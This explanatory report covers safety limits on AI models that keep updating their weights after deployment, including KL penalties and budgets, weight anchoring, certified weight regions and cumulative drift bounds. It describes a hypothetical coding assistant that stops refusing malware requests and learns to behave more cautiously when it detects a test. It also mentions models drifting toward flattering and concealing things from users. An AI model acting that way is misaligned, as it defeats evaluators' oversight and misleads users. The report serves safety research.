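# Limiting weight updates in AI models that keep learning after deployment

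## How a deployed model's weights change, and four ways to limit it

An AI language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly the units of its neural network affect one another and so determine what the model writes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until its performance improves (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The US telecommunications agency NTIA counts the weights of intermediate checkpoints as model weights, along with those of fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on extra data after the main training.

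Most chatbots use the same checkpoint, or saved copy of the model's weights, from one conversation to the next. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The company trains the model, stops changing the weights, tests the fixed model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and releases it. Months later it may collect feedback, train a second version and repeat the cycle. Because the weights don't change while customers are using the model, the test results still apply to it. A checkpoint that has passed a full safety evaluation is a vetted checkpoint.

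Continual learning breaks this arrangement. The term covers any lasting change to a model from what it encounters after deployment. Some forms leave the weights alone. For example, a chatbot can keep notes on earlier conversations and look them up later, and someone can delete a note that turns out to be harmful. An online weight update is a change to the weights themselves, computed from live use and applied to the running service. The Oxford group points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights.

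### A coding assistant that stops refusing

The Oxford group illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. When evaluators ask it to write malware before release, CodeBot refuses and explains why, so it passes. After release, its weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Occasionally a user pushes back on a refusal: "I'm a security professional, I need this for penetration testing." Many of these users are telling the truth, and others are just annoyed developers. If the updates reward whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually harmless, and over thousands of conversations it becomes less likely to refuse. The evaluators' report then no longer describes the product, even though nobody attacked it and no engineer decided on the change.

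CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of whether refusals would erode or how fast, which depends on what the company rewards. It does show why they might erode: the model's trained refusals are stored in the same weights that the updates change, and nothing protects them. The Oxford group adds two variants. In one, CodeBot learns from legitimate conversations among security researchers and ends up knowing more about breaking into systems than it did when evaluators tested it. In the other, it learns to recognize signs of a test, such as formal phrasing and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously when it sees them.

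These updates usually use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. When the rewards come from customers, the service typically records what a user does after a reply, such as whether an edit stays in the code, and software turns that record into a number, the reward. A training algorithm then changes the weights to make replies like the well-rewarded ones more probable, and the company tests the updated model before serving it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can do this as often as every five hours.

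A company can keep a model's main weights frozen and train only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The best-known kind is LoRA ("low-rank adaptation"). The AI researcher Stephanie Chan, in a talk she updated in February 2026, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, lists adapters among the incomplete solutions because engineers mostly use them for a single round of learning rather than building each round on the last.

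In a 2026 position paper, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe memory features as already in wide use and weight modification after deployment as still "under research". That description fits large general-purpose chatbots better than it fits coding tools. Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees and $45 million in new funding, sells a service that lets customers connect an openly available model to their own applications and retrain it automatically on the feedback.

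### Four limits

Proposals for keeping such learning safe often use four kinds of limit. Anchoring penalises or blocks movement away from a chosen earlier model, called the reference or anchor. Caps limit how much each update can change the model and how often updates can happen. Staged promotion tests an update, then releases it to small shares of the traffic before everyone receives it. Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint when something has gone wrong.

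The anchor can be fixed or moving. A fixed anchor is the same vetted checkpoint for every update. A moving anchor is replaced by the latest model after every update or every few updates. This gives the model more room to learn, but it doesn't limit cumulative drift, the model's total movement away from the vetted checkpoint, because each new anchor is set wherever the model has ended up.

By contrast, a recent preprint describes a model that started every session from its original weights, so neither gains nor drift could accumulate. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model of 27 billion weights access to its own weights and let it edit some of them, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The result covers one model family,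 and the newspaper found no independent replication.

For staged promotion, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes release gates that block an update unless it meets set standards of safety and performance. The paper is for businesses that build software on another company's model, which the provider may change without announcing a new version, so the customer runs the gates. A provider that updates its own model can use the same kind of gate before any customer sees the change.

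### How far is far?

Anchors and caps both need a measure of distance. One option is to measure the weights. Parameter anchoring penalises or forbids movement of the weights themselves, whatever that movement does to the model's behaviour. The other option is to compare outputs, and here the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Given a prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible reply *y*. Write π for the updated model's probabilities and π₀ for the reference's. Then

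$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm.

Suppose that only two replies are possible to a request for malware, refusing and complying. The vetted CodeBot refuses 99% of the time and the updated one 90%. The divergence of the updated model from the vetted one is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01), which is −0.086 + 0.230, or about 0.144 nats. Swapping the two models gives about 0.071 nats. The second term is large because the updated model complies 10% of the time, while the vetted model complies only 1% of the time.

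The vetted CodeBot opens half its answers with code and half with an explanation, and after an update it opens 76% of them with code. This harmless change comes to 0.142 nats, practically the same as a tenfold rise in compliance with requests for malware, because the formula compares the probabilities of replies, not their meaning.

Engineers usually average the divergence over many prompts. If one prompt in a thousand asks for malware and the model's behaviour is unchanged on the rest, the average is 0.000144 nats, a thousandth of the divergence on the malware prompts. The expected divergences at each token (a word or piece of a word) also add up over a reply, so a limit of 0.01 nats per token permits as much as 5 nats over a reply of 500 tokens. A stated limit is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each token or to the whole reply.

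Engineers build the divergence into training in two ways. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the reward *r*, so that the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where β sets the price of moving. A large enough reward can still pay that price. A KL budget instead maximises the reward subject to the condition that the divergence stays at or below some amount ε, and no reward buys an exception.

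Some cruder measures may be easier to act on. *RADE* (2026) proposes running two consecutive versions of a system on a standing set of test requests and counting how often they choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. Some of these changes may be improvements, but engineers can use them to find requests to inspect. The count misses any change in what an answer contains when both versions answer. It also compares each version with the one just before it, so used alone it behaves like a moving anchor.

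A different weakness of bounding the weights is that a model can stay within the bound and still be broken. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on small compressed models, starts from the view that the main obstacle to continual learning is "loss of certification". The test reports, safety reviews and any outside sign-off for a released checkpoint all refer to one exact set of weights. A compressed model stores rounded weights, and the method of Liu and colleagues keeps changes so small that rounding gives back the released file exactly. The update is stored in a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original. They do not claim that the original test results hold for the updated model, and one of their experiments shows that they may not. When they took an update whose training had already gone badly wrong and forced every weight back within its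 permitted range, the model stayed broken. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 2.1 million, while one released model they measured scored about 11 on one collection of text and 29 on another.

### Changes of skill and changes of goal

Companies let a model keep learning so that it gains knowledge and skill. Safety researchers worry most about a goal change, which is a lasting change in what the model pursues across situations. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between capabilities, meaning the tasks a system can perform and how well, and alignment, the propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions. When CodeBot learns more about breaking into computers, its skill has changed. The weakening of its refusals is harder to classify. It may be a narrow habit of yielding more easily to one kind of pushback. But if the model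 has come to pursue users' approval in general, its goal has changed, and it will flatter users and conceal things from them in settings unrelated to malware.

Someone who watched only the malware requests could not tell these two cases apart. In a related training failure, called goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new data. Another related failure, emergent misalignment, is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow, flawed data. If narrow training can have broad effects, the scope of the training may be a poor guide to how much the model changes.

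The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence on continual learning in AI agents, attributes changes in a model's goals to uncurated training data, the model's reflection on its own goals, and the spread of goals between copies of the model. It also distinguishes bounded updates, which keep the system within some distance of the checkpoint that underwent extensive behavioural testing before release, from unbounded updates, which let it drift arbitrarily far from that checkpoint. The post treats this distinction as a spectrum and adds a second, from legible updates, such as plain-text notes, to inscrutable ones, which weight changes usually are. It rates the risks as far more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable.

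By this definition, small updates are not necessarily bounded. If a service caps each update tightly but measures it against the previous version, the caps alone don't limit how far the model can move over many updates, though a further argument might establish a limit. A KL budget measured from a fixed anchor does bound the updates, but only in what the KL divergence measures.

### What people disagree about

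It is disputed whether these limits prevent a model's goals from changing or only slow the change. The argument for prevention is that if the vetted checkpoint rarely did harm, and no permitted update can move the model far from it, the updated model should rarely do harm either. The Oxford group's proposal for "drift bounds", with automatic re-evaluation when a model strays too far, relies on similar reasoning. The LessWrong post also expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits before release will suffice where learning is stored as text and sufficiently bounded. For weight updates, the argument works only if distance is measured from a fixed checkpoint, using a measure that rises when harm does.

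Others expect the limits only to allow time for review. According to the LessWrong post, companies will plausibly keep their freely learning systems in-house and release snapshots only as fast as they can test them thoroughly. Fan and his co-authors likewise want a person to approve every model that has edited itself. On this view, slowing updates helps only if someone uses the extra time to review the model. Chan doubts that current methods allow this, because safety evaluations cost too much to run continually. She also warns that a model tested repeatedly may adapt to the tests.

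A more basic objection is that distance measures the wrong thing. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that parameter anchoring, which holds the weights close to their earlier values, does not prevent shifts in a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes a request. Such a shift can be enough to get past a refusal. The arithmetic above raises a similar doubt about KL divergence, which gives malware and formatting the same score. Defenders can reply that a better measure would meet the objection, but they then have to specify which internal features or outputs matter before knowing how the next update will affect them.

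The last position is that learning should not change the core weights at all. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that long context and good memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and is fairly confident of this despite not having reviewed the literature thoroughly. A milder version allows weight changes in only one part of the model. The Oxford group suggests separating stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from plastic ones that learn. Chan asks whether networks could have core modules that never change, and how anyone would ensure that the core holds the right things, but leaves both questions open. Under either version, a model can still behave differently when its notes or added parts change, so both still need some test of the whole system.

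Different kinds of evidence bear on these positions. A proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, including models not yet built, but it cannot show that a given product meets them or that the quantity it bounds is the one people care about. In a controlled experiment, researchers know exactly what they changed, so they can say that a particular update caused a particular shift. However, they usually work with smaller models and far fewer updates than a commercial service would run, so finding no goal change after ten updates does not rule out one after a thousand. Researchers use measurement studies to find out whether a test can detect that a model has changed. These studies can use commercial models, but the provider may not disclose what it altered, and a shift in behaviour does not by itself reveal a shift in goals. Reports from companies that update their products often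 cover real users and long runs of updates, but the company chooses the figures, and customers can be satisfied with a model whose goals have changed. Laws and company rules specify who must check an update and when, but other kinds of evidence are needed to determine whether such a check would detect a change of goal.

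## What theory guarantees about one bounded update

Proofs are easiest when engineers train a vetted checkpoint once and measure divergence from that same checkpoint. They can then calculate exactly what an ideal training run would produce. They can also calculate how much the probability of a bad event can rise under a given divergence limit when the vetted model almost never caused that event.

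### The model that a KL penalty produces

Consider the KL-penalised objective, E[*r*] − β·KL(π‖π₀), for a single prompt. Suppose that training could choose any probabilities it liked over the possible replies, with no limit from the size of the network or the length of the run. The best choice is then

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal updated model gives each reply its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward / penalty strength) and divided by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one.

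The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the updated model π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) gives a similar derivation line by line. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the identity to show that penalised training amounts to moving the model towards π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a revision of beliefs, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

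Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, complies with 1% of requests for malware before the update, and user approval gives complying a reward of 1 and refusing a reward of 0. How often the ideal updated CodeBot complies then depends on β. It complies 1.1% of the time when β is 10, 2.7% when β is 1, 60% when β is 0.2, and 99.6% when β is 0.1.

As β approaches infinity, every multiplier approaches 1 and the updated model becomes the reference. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward replies among those the reference gave a nonzero probability. A reply with zero probability would stay at zero whatever its reward, but the standard last step of a language model gives every token some probability above zero. In principle, then, a weak enough penalty lets the update move nearly all the probability to any reply that earns more reward than every other.

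A penalty gives a guarantee if the rewards have a known ceiling. If they all lie between 0 and *R*, then *Z* is at least 1, and no reply can become more than e^(*R*/β) times as likely as it was. With *R*/β at 10, that factor is about 22,000, which could raise a reply's probability from one in a million to 2.2%. The guarantee is weaker when the reward comes from a second model trained to score replies, because its scores may have no known ceiling. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives errors in such scoring models as the reason for having the penalty. It also explains that engineers usually compute the penalty at each token, as β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the updated and original models give the token actually written, while the reward arrives once at the end of the reply.

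### Penalty or budget

A KL budget leads to the same formula. If engineers maximise the reward subject to a divergence of at most ε, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives π₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z* again, where β now takes whatever value brings the divergence to exactly ε. (If the model can collect the highest reward without using up ε, the budget has no effect.)

When rewards grow, a fixed penalty allows a larger update, while a fixed budget still caps it. With a penalty of β at about 0.42, the update raises CodeBot's compliance from 1% to 10%, a divergence of 0.144 nats. If the company then doubles the weight on user approval, compliance rises to 55% under the same penalty. Under a budget of 0.144 nats, it stays at 10% however large the reward becomes.

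Penalties and budgets are less distinct in practice. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), engineers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. This makes the penalty behave like a budget, though the divergence can still end up above the target. Engineers can also train without a penalty and stop once the divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early. For the same divergence, they yield more of the reward used in training but no more of the reward the designers wanted.

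### The price of a rare event

Safety teams usually care less about the whole distribution than about one kind of bad reply. Let *q* be the probability that the vetted model produces such a reply and *p* the probability that the updated model does. Sorting all replies into "bad" and "not bad" discards detail, and discarding detail can only lower a KL divergence. Hence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

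If the budget is ε, the right-hand side is also at most ε, which caps *p*. The cap is exact because an update can reach it by making every bad reply more likely by one factor and every other reply less likely by another.

Suppose *q* is one in a million and *p* is 1%. The first term is 0.01 × ln(10,000), or 0.092. The second is about −0.010. The total is 0.082 nats, so any budget below that rules out the rise to 1%. For a service that receives a million such requests, that rise would increase the expected number of incidents from one to ten thousand.

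The right-hand side is zero when *p* equals *q* and rises steadily as *p* grows beyond it, until it reaches ln(1/*q*) when the event becomes certain. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) relies on the same properties in a proof about a different problem. For a one-in-a-million event, ln(1/*q*) is 13.8 nats, and a budget of that size or more places no limit on the event at all. Solving for *p* at smaller budgets gives these caps:

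| Budget for the whole reply | Cap if the vetted model's rate is one in a million | Cap if it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

As the right-hand column shows, a very safe starting point may not make up for a loose budget. Making the event a thousand times rarer in the vetted model doesn't even halve the cap, because the vetted model's rate enters the formula only through a logarithm.

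All of this assumes that the divergence runs from the updated model to the reference, so the average is weighted by the updated model's probabilities. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, choose this direction because if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the base policy (their term for the reference), the constraint keeps it very unlikely. The table supports this for budgets well below one nat but not for budgets of ten. With the models swapped, raising an event's probability from one in a million to 50% requires a divergence of 0.69 nats instead of 6.2. The average is then weighted by the reference's probabilities, and the reference so rarely produces the event that the event's increased probability barely affects the average.

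Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two models give to any event, is a worse measure to limit than KL divergence. It is almost the same for a rise from one in a million to 1% as for a rise from 50% to 51%, whereas KL divergence is about 400 times as large for the first rise. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a limit on total variation would have bad results even if the reference were a perfect imitation of a trusted person. Their main result, which concerns imperfect references, is covered with the proofs of harm within a budget.

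### Per token, per reply or per lifetime

By the chain rule for KL divergence, per-token limits add up over a reply. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats over a 1,000-token reply, which is enough for the one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of about 76%. Holding the event to 1% in a reply of that length would require a limit of about 0.00008 nats per token, more than a hundred times tighter.

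Whether an update can reach 76% depends on how the engineers enforce the limit. If they only require the average over the reply to stay below 0.01 nats, an update can concentrate nearly all 10 nats at the one token where the model refuses or begins to comply. If they enforce the limit separately at every token, the probability of an event decided by a single token can't rise above 0.16%. The probability of harm that develops over hundreds of small choices, such as advice that leans a little further with each sentence, can still rise much higher.

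A reply may also be too short a unit, because an agent that works for days writes many replies and the allowance adds up over all of them. Cohen and colleagues define their constraint over the agent's whole lifetime and take the worst case over everything the agent might observe.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that enforces a budget on the whole output, in this case to limit copying of copyrighted text. It pairs a "safe" model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a stronger model that may reproduce protected books. At each token, the system mixes the two models' probabilities as a weighted geometric mean, choosing the mixture closest to the stronger model that stays within the allowed divergence from the safe one. Any unused allowance carries forward, and when none is left, the next token comes from the safe model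 alone. By the chain rule, the total divergence from the safe model can't exceed the chosen budget, whatever the prompt. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the stronger model and the safe one. The system doesn't update any weights, but the safe model serves as a fixed anchor.

A 2026 proposal for agents that keep learning uses the vetted checkpoint in a similar way. The updated model generates text until its divergence from the vetted checkpoint, summed over the whole task, passes a threshold, and the vetted checkpoint then takes over. The proposers hope that training under this rule would teach the updated model to depart from the vetted one only at the few tokens where what it has newly learned matters most, though they are unsure whether the idea is among the most promising.

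### Which prompts the limit covers

The guarantees so far concern one prompt. Engineers can't compute the divergence for every prompt that users might send, so they compute it on a chosen set. During reinforcement learning, the natural choice is the current training batch. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, points out that the divergence on earlier tasks' prompts limits how much a model loses on those tasks, and that a penalty on the current task's prompts doesn't control this divergence. If CodeBot's update trains on database queries, a KL penalty on those queries doesn't guarantee anything about its behaviour on malware requests.

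An alternative is to test each update on a separate set of protected prompts before it goes live. Ariq and Shahid (2026) propose a gate that does this in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*. The gate tries a series of blends between the old weights and the newly trained ones, and accepts the blend nearest the new weights whose divergence stays within budget on every protected example. Using the worst example instead of the average prevents a large change on one prompt from being averaged out by thousands of unchanged ones. If no blend passes, the gate keeps the old weights.

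Ariq and Shahid then prove that such a test can also bound the divergence on prompts outside the set, under two assumptions. Every input worth protecting must lie within some distance ρ of a tested example in the model's internal representation, and the divergence must change by at most *L* per unit of that distance. The divergence on every protected input is then at most ε + *L*ρ. They didn't estimate *L* or ρ for any real system, and they say their experiment doesn't validate the coverage assumption. Random sampling also covers rare cases poorly. It takes about three million random examples to have a 95% chance of drawing even one from a region that accounts for a millionth of the traffic, so someone has to add the dangerous prompts on purpose.

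Unlike the rare-event calculation, their gate measures divergence from the old model to the new one, which penalises the loss of old behaviour more than the arrival of new behaviour. Under their main budget of 0.05 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million action could rise to almost 5%. The same budget in the other direction would limit it to about 0.6%. The gate also compares each update with the version already running, so its anchor moves as the model is updated.

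The small test used a single layer of weights to classify six human activities from smartphone sensor data. Final accuracy was 84.42% for a model that never learned after its initial training, 88.48% for the gated model, and 93.04% for ordinary retraining. The gated model lost none of its earlier accuracy, while ordinary retraining lost about one percentage point. The gate therefore gave up roughly half of the gain from ordinary retraining to prevent that small loss.

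### Anchoring the weights

Limits on the weights seem to avoid the choice of prompts, because a model whose weights haven't moved behaves the same way on every prompt. In its plainest form, parameter anchoring adds to the training loss (the number that training tries to make small) a penalty on the squared distance from the vetted weights θ₀:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2,$$

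where λ sets the strength. This treats all weights alike, although a large change to one weight may do nothing while a tiny change to another alters many replies.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own price:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

Here *F*ᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight. When it is high, a small change to the weight changes the predictions a lot. *FGCARL* (2026), a method for segmenting medical images, gives the usual justification. Near the end of training on an old task, the slope of that task's loss is about zero, so the main effect of a small move on the loss is proportional to the loss's curvature times the square of the move. The Fisher information approximates this curvature. Ignoring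 how weights interact leaves one number per weight, which gives the formula above.

The same quantity links weights to KL divergence. For a small change δ in the weights,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_0+\delta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

where *F* is the full Fisher matrix, including the interactions. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) builds on this relation to measure how much an update changes a model's predictions. For small steps, then, elastic weight consolidation is roughly a KL penalty that engineers can apply without running the old prompts again. *RL Forgets!* proposes it, in effect, as the repair for its mismatch: a Fisher-based stand-in for the divergence on earlier tasks, with the movement of the weights as a cheap proxy for the Fisher information itself.

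The approximation is close for small steps but can be far off for large ones. Suppose a CodeBot has a single weight, which sets the log-odds of complying with a request for malware. At 1% compliance, its Fisher information is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. For a step that raises compliance to 1.1%, the approximate divergence is 0.000046 nats and the true divergence is 0.000049. For a step that raises compliance to 10%, the approximation is 0.028 nats, about a fifth of the true 0.144. The error is unsafe here because the approximation underestimates the divergence. It uses the weight's sensitivity at the start of the step, but that sensitivity increases as compliance rises.

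Researchers disagree about how much this matters in large models. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, derive the same ½δᵀ*F*δ expression for the loss of alignment, with the Fisher matrix computed on alignment data, and conclude that the safe updates form an ellipsoid around the starting weights. On LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, their predictions matched the actual degradation across 30 tasks with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that a fixed Fisher matrix is valid only in a "vanishingly small neighborhood" of the starting point, because the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move and a direction that was harmless at first can become dangerous. Both could be right if the weights moved only a short distance in the 30 tasks. In that case, the good fit would be reassuring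 evidence about one bounded update but much weaker evidence about a long run of them.

Neither side's argument removes another weakness. The Fisher information depends on the prompts engineers choose for computing it, so a weight that matters only for requests missing from those prompts gets a penalty near zero.

Elastic weight consolidation is also a penalty, so a strong enough reward can override it and degrade safety without limit, as Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) observe in *SafeAdapt*. They propose a hard boundary in weight space instead.

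### Certified regions of weights

A hard boundary is only useful if somebody has shown that the model behaves well everywhere inside it. Nobody had computed what the model would do within the rounding range that Liu and colleagues used. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for computing such a guarantee. The method starts with a specification, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task, and draws a box around the current weights, with a lowest and a highest permitted value for each. It then passes these intervals through the network in place of single numbers. The resulting range for each output is certain to contain the output of every model in the box, and finding it takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. An optimiser widens the box for as long as the worst case still meets the specification.

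After that, engineers can train the model on any data with any algorithm, as long as they clip each weight back into its interval. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data, so it holds even if an attacker chose them. To protect several old tasks, engineers keep the weights inside all the boxes at once. The guarantee has some statistical uncertainty because the specification refers to a population of inputs and the engineers have only a sample. By the standard inequality that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, 1,000 test examples leave a margin of 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is acceptable for an accuracy target but much too wide for a guarantee about one-in-a-million events.

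The experiments used small problems. A network with two convolutional layers learned handwritten digits two at a time. ResNet18, a modest-sized image classifier, trained fully on its first task and then changed only its last layer. The method also worked on text representations from several companies' language models, but those models' own weights stayed frozen. Only a single layer on top was trained to classify hate speech or the sentiment of reviews.

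The box can leave little room for learning. In the hardest version of the digit test, a network inside an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the method used a sample of the second task's data in advance and froze 82.5% of the weights so that the box could widen along the others. The problem gets worse with depth, because the computed ranges get looser with every layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers may end up effectively frozen.

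Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli apply the idea to reinforcement learning agents in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, presented at the ICML 2026 workshop *Continual Adaptation at Scale*. Their method, CertAlign, needs a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. It finds a box of weights in which the agent's top choice is safe in every state that offers an unsafe action, and it clips every later update back into the box. They tested it in two simple simulated games, Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander. Their SafeAdapt preprint, from earlier the same year, describes the approach in full.

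In SafeAdapt's version of Frozen Lake, an agent learns to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, and then learns a new layout. After unrestricted retraining, only 10% of its runs on the old layout were safe, compared with 60% with elastic weight consolidation and 100% with the certified box, averaged over ten training runs. All three methods solved the new layout perfectly. On grids up to eight by eight, the certified agent stayed safe on the old layout but did slightly worse on the new one.

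The theorem behind these results assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. Chatbots usually sample, so they sometimes take a less probable one. In a state with three safe actions and one unsafe action, the certificate requires the safe actions to have a combined probability above 75%. An agent that sampled from the same probabilities could therefore pick the unsafe action almost a quarter of the time and still have a valid certificate.

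The theorem also assumes a finite list of states, which a program builds and the method checks one by one. This is easy for a small grid. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^5000 different replies of 1,000 tokens, and each partial reply is a separate state. The same certificate for CodeBot would need a way to group those states and a rule for deciding which ones count as helping to write malware.

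## What theory says about many small updates in a row

With a fixed anchor, the limit on total drift doesn't grow with the number of updates. If a company keeps every new version's divergence from the same vetted checkpoint within 0.01 nats for a whole reply, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under that checkpoint has a chance below 0.16% under both the first version and the thousandth.

A moving anchor, which resets to the latest weights after each update, keeps each update small but doesn't directly limit the total change. A limit on the total has to come from adding up the limits on the individual updates, and that sum soon becomes too large to be useful.

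### Where the moving anchor comes from

Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted moving anchors to stop training from collapsing. John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, in 2015. A learning agent tries some actions, records the rewards, and uses this data to estimate how well a slightly different policy (its rule for choosing actions) would do. The estimate is reliable only for policies close to the one that gathered the data, because a very different policy would reach situations the data doesn't cover. TRPO therefore maximises the estimated reward while capping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, at 0.01 nats in their experiments. The agent then gathers new data, and the cap on the next update limits divergence from the new policy.

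Proximal policy optimization (PPO) followed in 2017 and requires less computation. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, relative to the policy that gathered the data.

Schulman and colleagues designed both methods to prevent a single ruinous update, not to keep an agent near its starting point. A simulated robot that begins by falling over has to end up far from where it started, and it can get there because each update is limited relative to the latest version of the agent rather than the original. A company that uses the same kind of cap on a deployed model also lets that model move far from its original version over many updates.

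### How the bound grows

KL divergences can't simply be added up, because they don't obey the triangle inequality: the divergence between the first and third versions of a model can be much larger than the two steps between them combined. Total variation distance does obey it. Write π*ₖ* for the model after *k* updates and suppose that each update stays within ε nats of the version before. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts each cap into a total variation distance of at most √(ε/2). Adding the steps gives

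$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_K,\pi_0)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1})\;\le\;K\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

With a cap of 0.01 nats per update, √(ε/2) is about 0.071, so one update can change the probability of any event by at most 7.1 percentage points, and ten updates by at most 71. After 15 updates the bound is 106 points, which guarantees nothing because no probability can change by more than 100. A service that updated every five hours would reach that point in just over three days. Because of the square root, cutting the cap a hundredfold, to 0.0001 nats, makes the bound last only about ten times as long.

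In *Memory-Managed Long-Context Attention*, Zou and Donz (2026) state this result as a theorem on cumulative drift that allows a separate cap for each update. The theorem is about a model that changes its own weights while working on one problem, but the algebra is the same for updates spread over months. It holds for one fixed history (everything the model has seen so far) at a time, so a cap measured on the training examples doesn't control what happens after unmeasured histories or what the model does with outside tools. Zou and Donz also prove that if an updated model differs at all from the old one, it does worse under some way of scoring their actions, so no step size is safe for every purpose. They haven't tested these results on a system that learns this way.

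An empty bound doesn't prove that the model has moved far. Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events, and a sum of distances assumes that every step goes the same way. To see how far the steps could really take a model, one can apply the exact cap for a single update again and again, each time starting from the probability that the last update reached. For an event that starts at one in a million, with 0.01 nats per update, the results are:

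| Updates | Highest probability the event can reach | Limit from Pinsker and the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 35% |
| 10 | 36% | 71% |
| 15 | 71% | none |
| 20 | 96% | none |

The event can pass 50% at the twelfth update. The divergences of the twelve steps add up to 0.12 nats, but the twelfth version diverges from the vetted checkpoint by more than 6 nats. Even a reply to which the vetted checkpoint gives a probability of e^(−1000) needs only about one more update to pass 50%.

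These figures are upper bounds, reached only if every update uses its whole allowance to make the same event more likely. How close a real service comes to them depends on how consistently its updates push in the same direction.

### Steady pushes and random ones

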